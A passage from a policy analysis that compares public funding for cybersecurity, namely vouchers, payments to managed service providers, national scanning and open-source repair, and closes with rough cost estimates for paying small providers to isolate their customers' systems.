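| Vouchers | Most recipients would not have bought the service, and their breaches harm others | Firms cannot afford to comply, or there are too many to inspect |
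| Payments to MSPs | A break-in could reach many customers or a critical one, and testing confirms that they are now separate | The MSP is too small for the rules or would give up critical customers |
| National scanning | Organisations act on the warnings | They don't know about the flaws, rather than knowing and ignoring them |

Open-source repair best meets these conditions for public money. Repaired open-source code is close to a public good, and DARPA's competition showed that AI can do part of the repair work. Scanning is also worth funding, because warnings have worked in an experiment and one service can cover thousands of organisations. If an organisation repeatedly ignores warnings about a flaw that endangers others, a deadline with a penalty would probably work better than another free scan.

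General vouchers look like the weakest option, since much of the money could go to firms that would have bought the defences anyway or whose breaches harm few others. Large MSPs can afford to separate their customers' systems from one another, so requiring them to do so is better than paying them. Payments make more sense for small MSPs with critical customers, if a trial shows that the separation lasts.

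The cost of such payments depends mainly on how well a government can target them. The British bill would leave about 12,000 MSPs outside its rules unless regulators designated them. Paying each one £20,000 to isolate its customers would cost about £240 million. If 500 of them serve a hospital, utility or bank, paying only those would cost £10 million, but the government would first have to identify them.
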